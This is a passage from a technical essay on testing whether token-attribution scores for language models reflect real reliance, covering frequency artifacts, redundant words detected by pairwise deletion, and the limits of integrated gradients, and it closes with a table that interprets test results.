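The researchers conclude that tokens that influence the whole prediction also drive the particular one. They may be right, but zeroing an influential token could also disrupt the model so much that almost any expected word becomes less probable. Ranking tokens by rarity also ignores which word is correct, so it might do well for the same reason. Replacing tokens with matched words instead of zeroing them would reduce the disruption.

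If the model itself gives rare words more influence, even a faithful attribution method may not predict the measured effects of changing words better than rarity does. The comparison should therefore focus on words whose effects differ from what rarity predicts, which are frequent words with large effects and rare words with little or no effect.

### Redundant words and hidden computations

Changing one word at a time can miss a word that the model uses. Suppose the note about Mr Szymborski also says that he has no known drug allergies. Replacing "not" with "now" would create a contradiction, but deleting either statement would leave the other to support the answer "yes". Each deletion would therefore have a measured effect of zero, even though deleting both statements would change the answer. Shapley values would give each statement half the credit, because they are also calculated from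 texts in which the other is absent.

An auditor can detect this by deleting two parts separately and together:

$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus ij})$$

If the output is 1 with either or both statements and 0 with neither, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value indicates redundancy. If the model needs both statements, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If their effects add up, the result is 0. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and three or more words may be redundant together, so the auditor would start with phrases that express the same information.

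Even a complete set of such tests would not show how a model reaches its answer. For example, two programs could use different methods to decide whether a sentence with several negations is positive or negative. One counts the occurrences of "not" and checks whether the total is even. The other starts at "positive" and switches to the opposite each time it reads "not". They give the same answer for every text, so every replacement, deletion and rewrite has the same effect on both.

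Integrated gradients can't distinguish such programs either, because one of the principles behind the method is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores. To tell the programs apart, an auditor would have to intervene on their internal steps, as path patching does in search models.

Similar performance is even weaker evidence. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) computed explanations for 100 equivalent versions of a French text classifier. For two short texts, every token had some importance in at least some versions. The versions may rely on different words, so they could respond differently to changed texts even if they are about equally accurate.

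Some mistakes have no visible cause in the input. In one case studied by Tan and colleagues, a small Qwen3 model calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote "0" where the next digit should have been "1". Attribution might show that the model used the numbers in the question, but the error was in what it did with them. On mathematics problems, a substantial share of mistakes remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers.

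| Test result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| High score, and matched replacements change the output | The model relies on the word. |
| High score, but no change from replacing the word alone or with related words | The score is probably wrong. If this happens mainly with rare words, suspect a frequency artifact. |
| No change from removing either of two words, but a change from removing both | The words are redundant, and the model can use either. |
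| Low score for "not", but replacing it changes the output | The method misses real reliance. |
| Low score for "not", and replacing it changes nothing | The score may be right, and the model may be ignoring a word it needs. |
| A rarer name raises the score but not the measured effect | The score contains a frequency artifact. |
| A rarer name raises both the score and the measured effect | The model may use rarity, or something else about the name. |
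| The method finds a planted rare word but not a planted common one | The method favours rare words, provided that the model learned both shortcuts. |
| The method beats random scores but not a rarity ranking | The test gives no evidence that the scores add anything to rarity. |
| Two models respond identically to every changed input | They rely on the same inputs but may compute the answer differently. |
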